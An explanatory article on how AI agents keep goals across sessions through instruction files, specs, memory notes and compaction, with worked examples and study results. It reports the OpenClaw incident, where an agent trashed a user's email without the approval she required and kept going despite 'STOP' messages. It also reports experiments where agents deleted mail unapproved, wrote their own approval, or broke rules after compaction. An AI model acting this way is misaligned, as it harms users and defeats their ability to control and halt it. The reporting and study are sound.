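# Specification files and persistent memory for AI agents whose goals change between sessions

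## How an agent carries a goal from one session to the next

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing replies. The model itself can only take in and produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, supplies tools for opening and editing files, running commands or searching the web. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example. When a user asks it to fix a failing test, it runs the tests, reads the error, edits the relevant source file and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this as a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, with the output of each action used to choose the next. The loop can run for dozens of steps without user input, so what the agent does depends heavily on the goal it is working from.

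Someone who builds a program with an agent over two weeks will start the agent many times and will probably change their mind about a few things. A human colleague would remember most of those changes, but an agent usually starts each session without them because of how a language model gets its input.

### What a session contains

Everything a model can take into account when it writes a response has to fit into its context window. The window holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, the files it has opened, the output of commands, and background instructions from the harness. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model was trained on. The model carries nothing over from one response to the next. A chat feels continuous because each new message goes to the model together with the conversation so far.

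Developers measure the context window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest windows on Anthropic's current models hold a million tokens, but an agent fills that space much faster than a person typing would. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user's request to fix a login bug takes up 45 tokens, and the first source file the agent opens takes up 2,400. Anthropic also notes that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, so keeping every word would have drawbacks even if there were room.

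A session is one continuous run of an agent. A new session starts with a new context window that doesn't contain the earlier conversation. The user can often reopen an old session instead, since Claude Code saves each session's transcript on disk and can reload it. This helps for a while, but the reopened window keeps filling up, and a colleague who starts the agent on another computer doesn't get the earlier conversation.

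When the context window is nearly full, the harness can make room by compaction, in which the model summarizes the older part of the conversation and the summary replaces it. According to Anthropic, the summary in Claude Code covers the user's requests, the main technical ideas, the files that mattered, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks. It leaves out full command outputs and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers who build on its models can keep the most recent turns word for word. What the user said early is therefore most at risk, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start of a conversation may get lost.

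Compaction doesn't have to delete the original text. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, keeps the full history on disk, and compaction changes only what the model receives on its next turn. But the model continues its work from the summary, which the user may have no easy way to check. The compacted item that OpenAI returns to developers, for example, is encrypted and not meant for people to read. Some harnesses check the summary themselves. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini CLI runs an extra turn after each summary, in which the model looks for missing critical information.

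A change of plan that exists only in conversation is at risk at each compaction and at much greater risk when the session ends. Text in a file is safer. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after every compaction and loads it when a new session starts.

### Three kinds of record

Users and developers have settled on roughly three places to put what should outlast a session.

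| Record | Who writes it | When the agent receives it | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The user or the team, or the agent when they ask | At the start of each session | Anyone with write access to the file |
| Spec | Often the agent drafts it and the user corrects it | When the user or the workflow brings it in | The user and the agent |
| Memory store | The agent, or software running in the background | Partly at the start, partly when the agent looks something up | The agent or its software; the user too, with limits in some products |

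An instruction file is a text file that holds standing rules for a project, such as which command runs the tests. Claude Code uses the name CLAUDE.md, and a number of other agents use AGENTS.md. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads its AGENTS.md files once per run, before doing any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. An edit made mid-session may therefore have no effect until someone restarts the agent. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends telling the agent to update AGENTS.md whenever the user corrects the agent, so that the correction carries over to later sessions.

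A spec (short for specification) sets out what the work should achieve, though Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found the term's use in AI-assisted programming "still in flux". Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, generates three files for each spec, according to Kiro's *Concepts*: requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks. To add a spec to a chat, the user types #spec and picks it from a list, and Kiro then adds all three files to the conversation. By default, Kiro loads its instruction files into every interaction, so the user doesn't need to add them.

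Practices vary widely in what happens to a spec after the first version of the work is finished. Böckeler separates three approaches. In the "spec-first" approach, people write a spec for the task at hand. In the "spec-anchored" approach, they keep it afterward and use it for maintenance. In the "spec-as-source" approach, they edit only the spec and never touch the code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes the general idea as treating the spec as the source of truth and the code as a secondary product. That works only if somebody keeps the spec accurate, and older software documentation often went out of date. A *living spec* is one that people or agents update whenever the agreed goal changes, so that it contains only current intent. A *change record* also keeps past versions or decisions, so a reader can see how the goal reached its current form.

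A memory store holds notes that the agent or its software saves for later sessions, usually without anyone asking. In Claude Code, the model decides during the session what is worth saving. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then extracts useful points from it. The process can also skip a round when the user is close to a usage limit. Something the user said late one day might therefore be missing from the store the next morning. Claude Code's notes are plain text that the user may edit or delete. For Codex, OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits and recommends putting rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other project documents.

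### The path of a revision

Suppose that on Monday a user asks an agent for an invoicing program that stores money as decimal numbers. The program stores a $19.99 invoice as 19.99, and the agent records this format in the project's instruction file. On Wednesday the user asks for whole cents instead, because calculations with fractions can introduce small rounding errors. The agent converts the existing code, and the same invoice is now stored as 1999. On Friday the user opens a new session and asks the agent to add refunds.

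Wednesday's change is a *revision*, which is a change the user makes to a goal, decision or rule agreed earlier. Four things have to happen for it to affect Friday's refunds.

1. Someone writes the change down outside the conversation.
2. Someone retires what it replaces, by deleting Monday's line or marking it as no longer in force.
3. The software loads the record into Friday's session.
4. The agent acts on it, and the refund code uses whole cents.

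*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) divides the life of stored information into finer stages, including separate ones for validating, organizing and auditing it, but four steps are enough to tell the main failures apart.

If the first step fails, Wednesday's decision is lost when that session ends. The instruction file still contains Monday's line, and on Friday the agent follows it. It records a full refund as 19.99 and subtracts that from an invoice of 1999. The result is 1979.01, so the program still counts almost 19.80 dollars as income from a customer who got everything back. This is a *forgotten revision*, a revision missing from the agent's context in a later session. The agent might avoid the mistake if it opens the invoice code and notices that the amounts are whole numbers. But the code shows what the program currently does, not necessarily what the user last agreed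 to, so the agent might instead conclude that the code violates the project's rules and convert the invoices back to decimals.

Now suppose the agent saved a note in its memory store on Wednesday, but nobody updated the instruction file. On Friday the window contains both "decimal numbers" and "whole cents". Monday's line is now a *stale assumption*, a recorded statement that was once true or agreed, no longer holds, and still guides the agent. It was also stale in the previous version of the story, but here the agent has the correct information too. Which line prevails depends on whether there is a *precedence rule*, a statement of which source to follow when two disagree. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. In Codex, instruction files closer to the folder where the user started the agent override more general ones, because they come later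 in the combined text. This rule depends on location, not date. If Monday's line is in the billing folder and Wednesday's is in the main project folder, the older decision takes precedence for an agent started in the billing folder. Ding and colleagues describe the general problem as stale memory overriding fresh observation because "nothing marks it as expired".

The third step can fail even when the records are correct. The user may have forgotten to bring the spec with the cents rule into the chat, or the background process may not have run yet. Size limits can also keep a rule out. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its memory index, whichever comes first, and Codex stops adding instruction files once they reach a combined limit, 32 KiB by default. For the agent on Friday, it is as if nobody had written the rule down. This is again a forgotten revision, but the remedy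 is different, because writing the rule again in the same unread place would not help. With no line about money in its context window, the agent has to work from the existing code or from whatever is common in the programs it learned from.

In a failure at the fourth step, the context window contains the correct rule and not the old one, but the agent still gets the refund code wrong. It may write amounts as decimals despite the rule, or it may follow the rule only in part. For example, it may store refunds in whole cents but fail to convert the "19.99" that a clerk enters in the refund form. Or the user may want a partial refund of 10 percent, which on 1999 cents is 199.9, so the program needs a rounding rule that nobody thought of on Wednesday. To act on a revision, the agent has to work out what else it changes, and a one-line note rarely spells that out.

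Any of these failures can lead to *drift*, a growing gap between what the user agreed to and what the agent pursues. One wrong refund module is only an error, but if next week's session copies its style for the monthly reports, and the session after that copies the reports, half the program may end up using decimals without anyone having decided on it. Drift can also start without any revision to the goal. An agent that adds store credit to the refunds because it seemed useful, and then adds a loyalty scheme, has left the agreed goal.

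### Why a correct file does not settle the matter

Records of this kind are meant to stop an agent from forgetting a revision, acting on a stale assumption or drifting. The evidence on how well they do this comes from an incident, widely used systems, field studies and controlled experiments, and much of it covers only one or two of the four steps.

If the instruction file contains the cents rule and nothing contradicts it, the first two steps have worked. The third is also fairly easy to check, since both Claude Code and Codex can list the instruction files they loaded. But these checks don't show whether the agent will follow the rule. Anthropic calls the contents of these files "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. Claude Code adds the file's text to the conversation as a message, alongside the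 user's requests and thousands of tokens of source code.

For rules that must hold without exception, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments regardless of what the model does. A hook suits the cents rule well because it could run a test after every edit and report any refund that includes a fraction of a cent. A test is much harder to devise for a goal like "keep the invoices easy to read for older customers", and many of the goals that users agree on with agents are closer to this kind.

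Even if Friday's refunds come out in whole cents, the agent may have copied the format from the invoice code without using the rule in the file. To find out whether the file made the difference, someone has to run the same task without it and compare the results.

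## The OpenClaw inbox incident: an instruction that was never written to a file

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI personal assistant, began clearing out the email inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini and instructed it from her phone. Her X post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

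Yue's rule about approval wasn't a revision of an earlier goal, and by her account it was lost in the middle of a session, not between sessions. But the weak point was the first of the four steps, because she had given the rule only in conversation and nobody had written it down.

### What happened to the inbox

The same workflow had gone well for weeks on Yue's small "toy inbox". Then, while OpenClaw was archiving old mail from other accounts, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives this order of events, and Willison (2026) reproduces her posts with a description of her screenshot.

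The screenshot shows the agent searching the inbox and then announcing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

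Accounts differ on how much she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of emails, and TechBriefly (2026) reports 200. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* says the agent deleted her entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete emails. The posts Willison reproduces contain no count. The command spared recent mail and a keep list, so a figure in the hundreds seems more likely than the entire inbox. The command also moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so some of it may have been recoverable.

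### Yue's explanation

Yue blamed compaction. Her real inbox was far larger than the toy one, and its emails filled the context window. OpenClaw then summarized the older part of the conversation, which included her instruction, and in her words the agent "lost my original instruction". It continued the cleanup without the condition she had set.

The screenshot fits this explanation, because the agent still had the cleanup's cutoff date and keep list while the approval rule had no visible effect. But the screenshot would look much the same if the rule had survived and the agent had ignored it. The summary itself would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published it. The AI Incident Database entry rests on one press report of Yue's account, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents compaction as what she "believes" happened. The agent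 later admitted to violating her instruction, but that is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain an error can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

Another user suggested that Yue might have told the agent elsewhere to be proactive. She replied that she had already deleted every such line she could find in its files, but added, "Maybe I missed something". If she did, an outdated line in a file that survives compaction may have prompted the agent to act just as her newer rule disappeared.

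Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have at least shown, in *Lost in Context Compaction*, that the mechanism can produce this behavior. They built an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave an agent nearly the same instruction as Yue's. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with compaction at 100,000 tokens. They ran the task 20 times up to that point, then continued each run separately with five neutral prompts, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted no mail before compaction, but afterward it deleted mail without approval in 30 of the sessions.

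The summary still contained the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions without it, 28 led to deletions (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 with it (8 percent). These numbers come from one model and 20 summaries, so they are rough, but they suggest that losing the rule makes a deletion much more likely, though not certain. In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. This kind of change may matter as much as the missing rule.

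### How often compaction loses a rule

The best figures on ordinary use come from coding. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real Claude Code sessions in which compaction had occurred. One language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction, and a second checked whether each one was in the next summary. The summaries omitted 19 percent of the constraints, or 24.5 percent when a different model judged them.

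Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of feature requirements, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. Yue's rule belongs with the last two. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. A lost feature requirement is also easier to recover because the half-built feature is often in the code, whereas a file that the agent was told not to touch looks like any other file. The study did not measure how often a dropped constraint led to a violation in these sessions.

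Repeated compaction causes more rules to be lost. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, because each summary builds on the one before and nothing restores a rule once it's gone. Rules were lost even though the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The problem may shrink as models improve, but three models are weak evidence of a trend.

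Wang and colleagues found far heavier losses, with only 17 percent of constraints surviving on average. Their main test was harsher. They placed a single constraint in the first message of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, the constraint was usually unrelated to the rest, and most of the models writing the summaries were open-weight. Salle and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide for a typical coding session. I am less sure that they are for an inbox, where a single sentence is also followed by a large amount of unrelated text.

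The length of the conversation and the position of the constraint both affected whether the constraint survived compaction. In one of the test scenarios, about 90 percent of constraints survived when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as conversations grew. Summaries of longer conversations were hardly longer, so a smaller share of the original fit into their few hundred tokens. In one setup with long conversations, 36 percent of constraints survived when they came at the start and 80 percent when they came just before compaction. This would explain why Yue could learn so little from weeks of success on a toy inbox, which may have been too small to ever trigger compaction.

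*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how this loss affects agents' behavior. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a stretch of routine work, then a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation available, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of cases, ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, which makes losing the rule more likely.

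The effect was mostly confined to rules that a model would have no reason to follow unless someone had stated them. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Deleting old newsletters is a normal task for an email assistant, so Yue's one-sentence instruction was probably the only thing preventing it.

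### What a file would have changed

Several commenters told Yue that the rule should have been in a file. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, gives the same advice because compaction removes instructions typed in the chat but keeps rules saved in MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md.

AGENTS.md holds instructions, and MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software inserts both files into the context window on every turn. They are separate from the conversation, so a bad summary of it can't remove them. However, by default the model receives only a shortened copy of any file over 12,000 characters.

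OpenClaw also keeps daily notes, which work differently. The agent normally has to look them up. This weakens a safeguard described in OpenClaw's *Memory overview*: just before compaction, the software runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. With the standard memory plugin, the agent can only add to the daily note during that turn. A rule rescued this way could therefore be safe on disk and still be missing from the context window when the agent resumes work. (This is how the late-2026 documentation describes it; the version Yue used may have differed.)

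Chen's results support the distinction. When the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept intact, compaction caused no increase in violations. When the rule was a memory entry within the conversation, violations rose by 45 points, close to the 50-point rise for an ordinary user instruction. The protection comes from the software putting the text back, not from calling it a memory.

So a line in AGENTS.md would very likely have kept Yue's rule in the agent's context, though it is less certain that the agent would have obeyed it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

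Chen got a better result by reinserting the rule after compaction, with no violations in any of the seven models. But those tests ended in a single decision, while the inbox agent could run for hundreds of turns and failed if it lapsed once. Yue's situation was closer to the inbox test. However, OpenClaw inserts its files on every turn, whereas Wang and colleagues restated the rule only once, so a rule kept in a file might have done somewhat better than 13 in 100.

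After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." Tom's Hardware identifies the file as MEMORY.md. The agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the incident hadn't changed the model, so the promise depended entirely on that line. If Yue later wants the agent to archive newsletters without asking each time, someone will have to change the line. OpenClaw recommends that notes about permission state when they apply and what lifts them.

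Software can collect such rules without the user's help. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, save any lasting constraint to a separate list and append the list to the summary. Over 90 percent of constraints survived, and agents chose the compliant answer in at least 93 percent of two-option test questions, up from about 54 percent. But as they describe it, the list only grows. If a user says "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later confirms, the outdated prohibition would stay on the list.

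None of this accounts for the messages Yue sent while the agent was deleting her mail. They were minutes old at most, and according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, recent messages stay intact. A rule in a file would have been no clearer than "Stop don't do anything". The model may have received the messages and carried on, or the harness may have held them back while the agent was busy. The public accounts don't settle which. The first is possible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) discusses another OpenClaw email agent that stopped following its user's instruction never to respond to requests from external domains, even though the instruction was still in the context window.

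Commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message containing only "stop", whereas each of her messages contained other words. If they were right, "stop" alone would have worked because the software acts on it without leaving the decision to the model. OpenClaw's approval settings control commands in the same way, so a required approval for deletions would not have depended on what the summary contained.

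## Claude Code: instructions the user writes and notes the agent writes

Claude Code keeps rules that should outlast a conversation in two places. People write the CLAUDE.md instruction file, and the agent writes *auto memory*, which holds notes based on the user's corrections and on what the agent learned while working. Every new session starts with text from both. Someone can easily revise one without updating the other, and Anthropic's documentation gives no rule for which takes precedence if they conflict.

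### Which CLAUDE.md files the agent gets

A project can have several CLAUDE.md files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four levels. A company can install a file on all its employees' machines, a user can keep one for all their own projects, a team can share one through the project's version control, and a user can add private notes on a single project in CLAUDE.local.md. Claude Code loads them in that order, from general to specific. It also loads files from the folders above the one where the user started it.

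All this text enters the context window one file after another. A later file doesn't replace an earlier one, so if a user's own file contains an instruction to use decimal amounts and the project's file contains one to use whole cents, the agent gets both instructions.

CLAUDE.md files in subfolders load only when the agent reads or edits something there. Users can limit a single rule in the same way by giving it a path pattern. For example, a rule with the pattern `src/billing/**` loads only when the agent reads, writes or edits a file in the billing folder. Anthropic recommends path patterns for large projects, and advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because the agent follows long files less reliably. But a path pattern can also keep the agent from seeing a revised rule when it applies. If someone limits the cents rule to `src/billing/` and the agent builds refunds in a new folder,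 `src/refunds/`, the rule won't load unless the agent also opens a billing file.

Claude Code can now read AGENTS.md directly, but by default it does so only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. If a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and one developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md to note down some test data, that developer's agent stops receiving the team's file, including later revisions, until the developer changes a setting.

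### What the agent writes down

Auto memory is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. The agent saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, the user's corrections and the approaches they have confirmed, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to information kept elsewhere, such as in an issue tracker. It skips anything it can work out from the code and anything CLAUDE.md already covers.

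Leaving out what the code already shows makes sense for the folder layout, but is less clearly right for a revision. After Wednesday's conversion, the invoicing code stores whole cents, so the agent might reasonably conclude there is nothing to save, even though Monday's line about decimals is still written down. Anthropic does want the agent to save decisions it can't derive from the code, so the agent could either save Wednesday's change or skip it.

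Each note is a separate text file, and MEMORY.md serves as the index, ideally with one line per note. The loading limit of 200 lines or 25 KB still applied to the index in November 2026. The notes don't load at the start of a session, so the agent opens one when it decides it needs it. The wording of the index line therefore matters a lot on Friday. "Store money as whole cents" would be enough by itself, whereas "decision about money format" helps only if the agent opens the note before writing the refund code.

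When the index gets close to the limit, Claude Code reminds the agent to shorten it by merging entries or dropping stale ones. If the agent goes over the limit anyway, it gets an error message with an instruction to rewrite the index. The agent has to judge which entries are stale, so it can drop one that is still current or keep one that is out of date. Claude Code records the date of the last write in notes that have a standard header, which gives the agent some help.

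Users can also judge the notes themselves, using the /memory command, which lists the instruction files and opens the folder of notes for editing. The index is a separate file, so someone who deletes a note by hand should probably check the index for a leftover line. Unedited notes stay indefinitely, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note can remain after the transcript that would explain it is gone.

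### The invoicing revision in both records

The project's CLAUDE.md contains Monday's line, "store money as decimal numbers". The text in the agent's context on Friday depends heavily on how the user phrases Wednesday's change.

If the user says only "use whole cents from now on", the agent converts the code and may or may not save a note. If the user says "remember that we store money as whole cents", the agent saves the rule, but according to Anthropic it goes to auto memory, not CLAUDE.md. The user could reasonably think the rule has been replaced, but Monday's line is still in CLAUDE.md. Only a request that names both the file and the rule to change, such as "change the money rule in CLAUDE.md to whole cents", is likely to record the new rule and remove the old one. "Add this to CLAUDE.md" could leave two contradictory lines in the file.

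In the "remember" version, Friday's session starts with Monday's rule in full and Wednesday's rule as a line in the index. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions in CLAUDE.md files and rules, and there is little reason to expect better when one of the instructions is a memory note. Anthropic has become more cautious about a related conflict, between a project's rules and the user's personal rules. In the June 2026 version of its documentation, the project's rules had "higher priority" because they loaded later. By November, Anthropic said that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either.

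Dates don't solve the problem, because the memory note may be dated Wednesday but Monday's line has no date. The agent could look up the line's age in the project's version history, but only if it first noticed the conflict and thought to check.

A colleague could be worse off than the user, because CLAUDE.md is shared with the project while auto memory stays on the machine where the agent wrote it. If the colleague opens the project on another laptop on Friday, the agent there gets Monday's line but not Wednesday's change about cents. The user's agent gets both, even though they contradict each other. A subagent, which is a helper with its own context window, can also miss the change on the user's own machine, because most subagents don't receive the main agent's notes.

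Claude Code has a command for finding such problems, /doctor prompt-audit, which makes the agent look for outdated instructions and contradictions between files, then propose edits for the user to approve. By default it covers the instruction files and several other kinds of configuration, but Anthropic's list doesn't include the memory notes. The command could therefore catch a contradiction about money between two CLAUDE.md files but miss one between CLAUDE.md and a note, unless the user points it to the notes folder.

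To retire Monday's line, the user can delete it or turn it into an HTML comment. Claude Code removes HTML comments before it loads the file, so the agent starts with only the current rule, while the team still has a record of the old one. The agent will see the old line if it opens the file itself, so it helps to note in the comment that the rule no longer applies.

### Written instructions and hooks

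Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and that description also applies to the memory notes. The software does not check the model's actions against either record afterward.

A hook can stop an action before it happens because Claude Code runs it, not the model. Before an edit, Claude Code can pass a script a description of the planned change. If the script rejects the edit by ending with exit code 2, Claude Code cancels it and gives the agent the script's explanation so that the agent can try something else. For the invoicing program, a script could reject any edit that defines an amount of money as a decimal.

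Hooks have gaps too. A script that crashes with a different exit code usually lets the action go ahead, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks. A hook attached to the editing tools misses changes the agent makes through shell commands. Hooks can also filter commands by pattern, but Anthropic describes this matching as best-effort and recommends the permission settings for strict prohibitions.

Some hooks only supply text. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that puts key instructions back into the conversation after each compaction. The agent may still ignore these instructions, just as it may ignore a rule kept in a file. Another type of hook uses a language model to approve or reject the action. This can cover goals too vague for a script to check, but it again depends on a model's judgment.

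A hook can also go stale. If the team had written a script on Monday to reject whole-number amounts, it would have blocked the conversion on Wednesday. The user would at least find out immediately, whereas a stale line in CLAUDE.md can influence the agent for weeks before anyone notices.

### Codex and Gemini CLI

OpenAI's Codex handles instruction files in a similar way, but it also lets a file called AGENTS.override.md replace the AGENTS.md in the same folder. OpenAI suggests using this for temporary changes. Codex leaves the old text out, so the model doesn't have to choose between two versions. Codex's precedence rule for files in different folders is less reliable, because the model still receives both versions. Codex's memory feature is off by default, unlike Claude Code's.

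According to Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, Gemini CLI combines the text of files called GEMINI.md and sends it with every prompt. The user can display exactly what the model receives and reload the files after an edit. Gemini CLI's experimental memory feature, also off by default, is much more cautious than Claude Code's. According to Google's *Auto Memory*, a background process drafts notes from past sessions and puts them in an inbox, and none takes effect until the user approves it. The user would at least see a note about cents before it took effect. But the process ignores sessions with fewer than ten user messages, so it could miss a change of mind in a short session. It also can't propose edits to the project's shared GEMINI.md, where Monday's line would be.

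In June 2026 Google stopped offering Gemini CLI to free users and consumer subscribers and moved them to its successor, Antigravity CLI, though business subscribers kept their access. GitHub Copilot checks a note against the code before using it.

### Do correct instruction files help?

All of this assumes that an agent works better with a correct instruction file than without one. Researchers tested this in three 2026 experiments by running the same coding tasks with and without the file.

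Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest of them. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and gave the tasks to four combinations of agent and model. Each combination attempted every task once without a file, once with the developers' file and once with a file that an AI model generated using the agent's own setup command. A task counted as solved if the code passed all the tests.

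The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the files had no effect. Generated files lowered the rate by about 2 points, which could also easily be due to chance. Costs rose more clearly, by about 19 percent with the developers' files and 23 percent with the generated ones. For Claude Code, the developers' file raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. The team also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real GitHub issues, and again found higher costs and no reliable change in success.

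In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models to see whether the way the text reaches the agent matters. The agents worked with no instruction file, with the whole file inserted automatically, or with a set of wiki pages they could look up when needed. They attempted 17 tasks from three Python projects (15 for Claude Code) three times under each condition, for 288 evaluated runs in total.

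| Experiment | Agent and model | Solved without a file | Solved with the developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 70.3% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 55.8% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Khatri | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% |
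| Khatri | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% |

With the wiki pages, Claude Code solved 55.6 percent and Codex 52.9 percent. None of Khatri's differences are statistically significant, but with so few tasks, that is weak evidence of no effect. Khatri calculates that the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time. The attempts that almost succeeded are more informative. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the required optimization but introduced a bug. Khatri found no near miss that a fact in the instruction file would have fixed.

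Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured speed instead. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 code changes of at most 100 lines each from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 29 percent, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the model's median output fell 17 percent. The median total number of tokens, which is mostly input, hardly changed. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they looked through 50 of the outputs to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

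### Why speed and correctness came out differently

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. An instruction file mostly contains directions for working on the project, such as which command runs the tests. Those directions can change how long a task takes without changing whether the agent can solve it. Most of the facts in the file are also available elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects, the generated files did raise success, by 2.7 percent on average.

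Whether the agent gets faster or slower seems to depend on what the file asks for. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents with a file ran more tests and read more files, which added to the cost. With GPT-5.2, removing the section on testing from the generated files cut the cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37, with almost no change in success. The file in one of Khatri's projects instead warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt went from about 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such change.

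Lulla and colleagues also suggest that their agents worked faster because a description of the project saved them from exploring it. Gloaguen and colleagues' data don't support this, since agents with an instruction file needed about as many steps as agents without one, or more, to reach the first relevant piece of code. However, Lulla and colleagues used only small tasks and chose instruction files that covered the project's structure and conventions, so their files may have suited the tasks better. Khatri proposes that the earlier experiments disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two models.

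None of the three experiments included a changed goal. Each task was a single session that started from a fixed snapshot of the project, with an instruction file from the same moment and a prompt that described the whole goal. The file therefore never had to preserve a decision from one session to the next. The researchers also didn't set out to test files that contradict the code, though a separate experiment with 40 projects did. For these reasons, the success rates are weak evidence of whether a line in CLAUDE.md would have saved Friday's refunds.

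In Gloaguen and colleagues' data, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this gap may exist because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it, but adding a file to the same tasks also increased the use of uv. So an agent will often follow a short, concrete instruction once it has loaded, at least one as simple as which tool to use. That helps if someone has put the cents rule in CLAUDE.md, but if Monday's line is still there, the agent may follow that too.

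## Plans and progress files that agents update during long tasks

An instruction file holds rules for every session but usually doesn't record progress on a particular task. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a way for agents to keep that record in files during tasks that last hours or days. OpenAI's design lets the agent rewrite the whole plan, including the goal, while in Anthropic's, an agent writes out the goal in detail at the start and later sessions must not change it. This difference matters most when the user changes the goal partway through.

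### OpenAI's execution plan

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) describes a setup in which Codex writes an execution plan and updates it while working. AGENTS.md contains an instruction to use these plans for complex features and large refactors, and PLANS.md specifies what each plan must contain.

Each plan has to make sense to a reader who has only the plan and the project's current files, with "no memory of prior plans", much like an agent at the start of a session. Such an agent couldn't follow a line like "use the money format we agreed on". OpenAI therefore requires the plan to repeat every assumption it relies on, explain technical terms, and give full file paths and exact commands. A new session should be able to restart from the plan alone.

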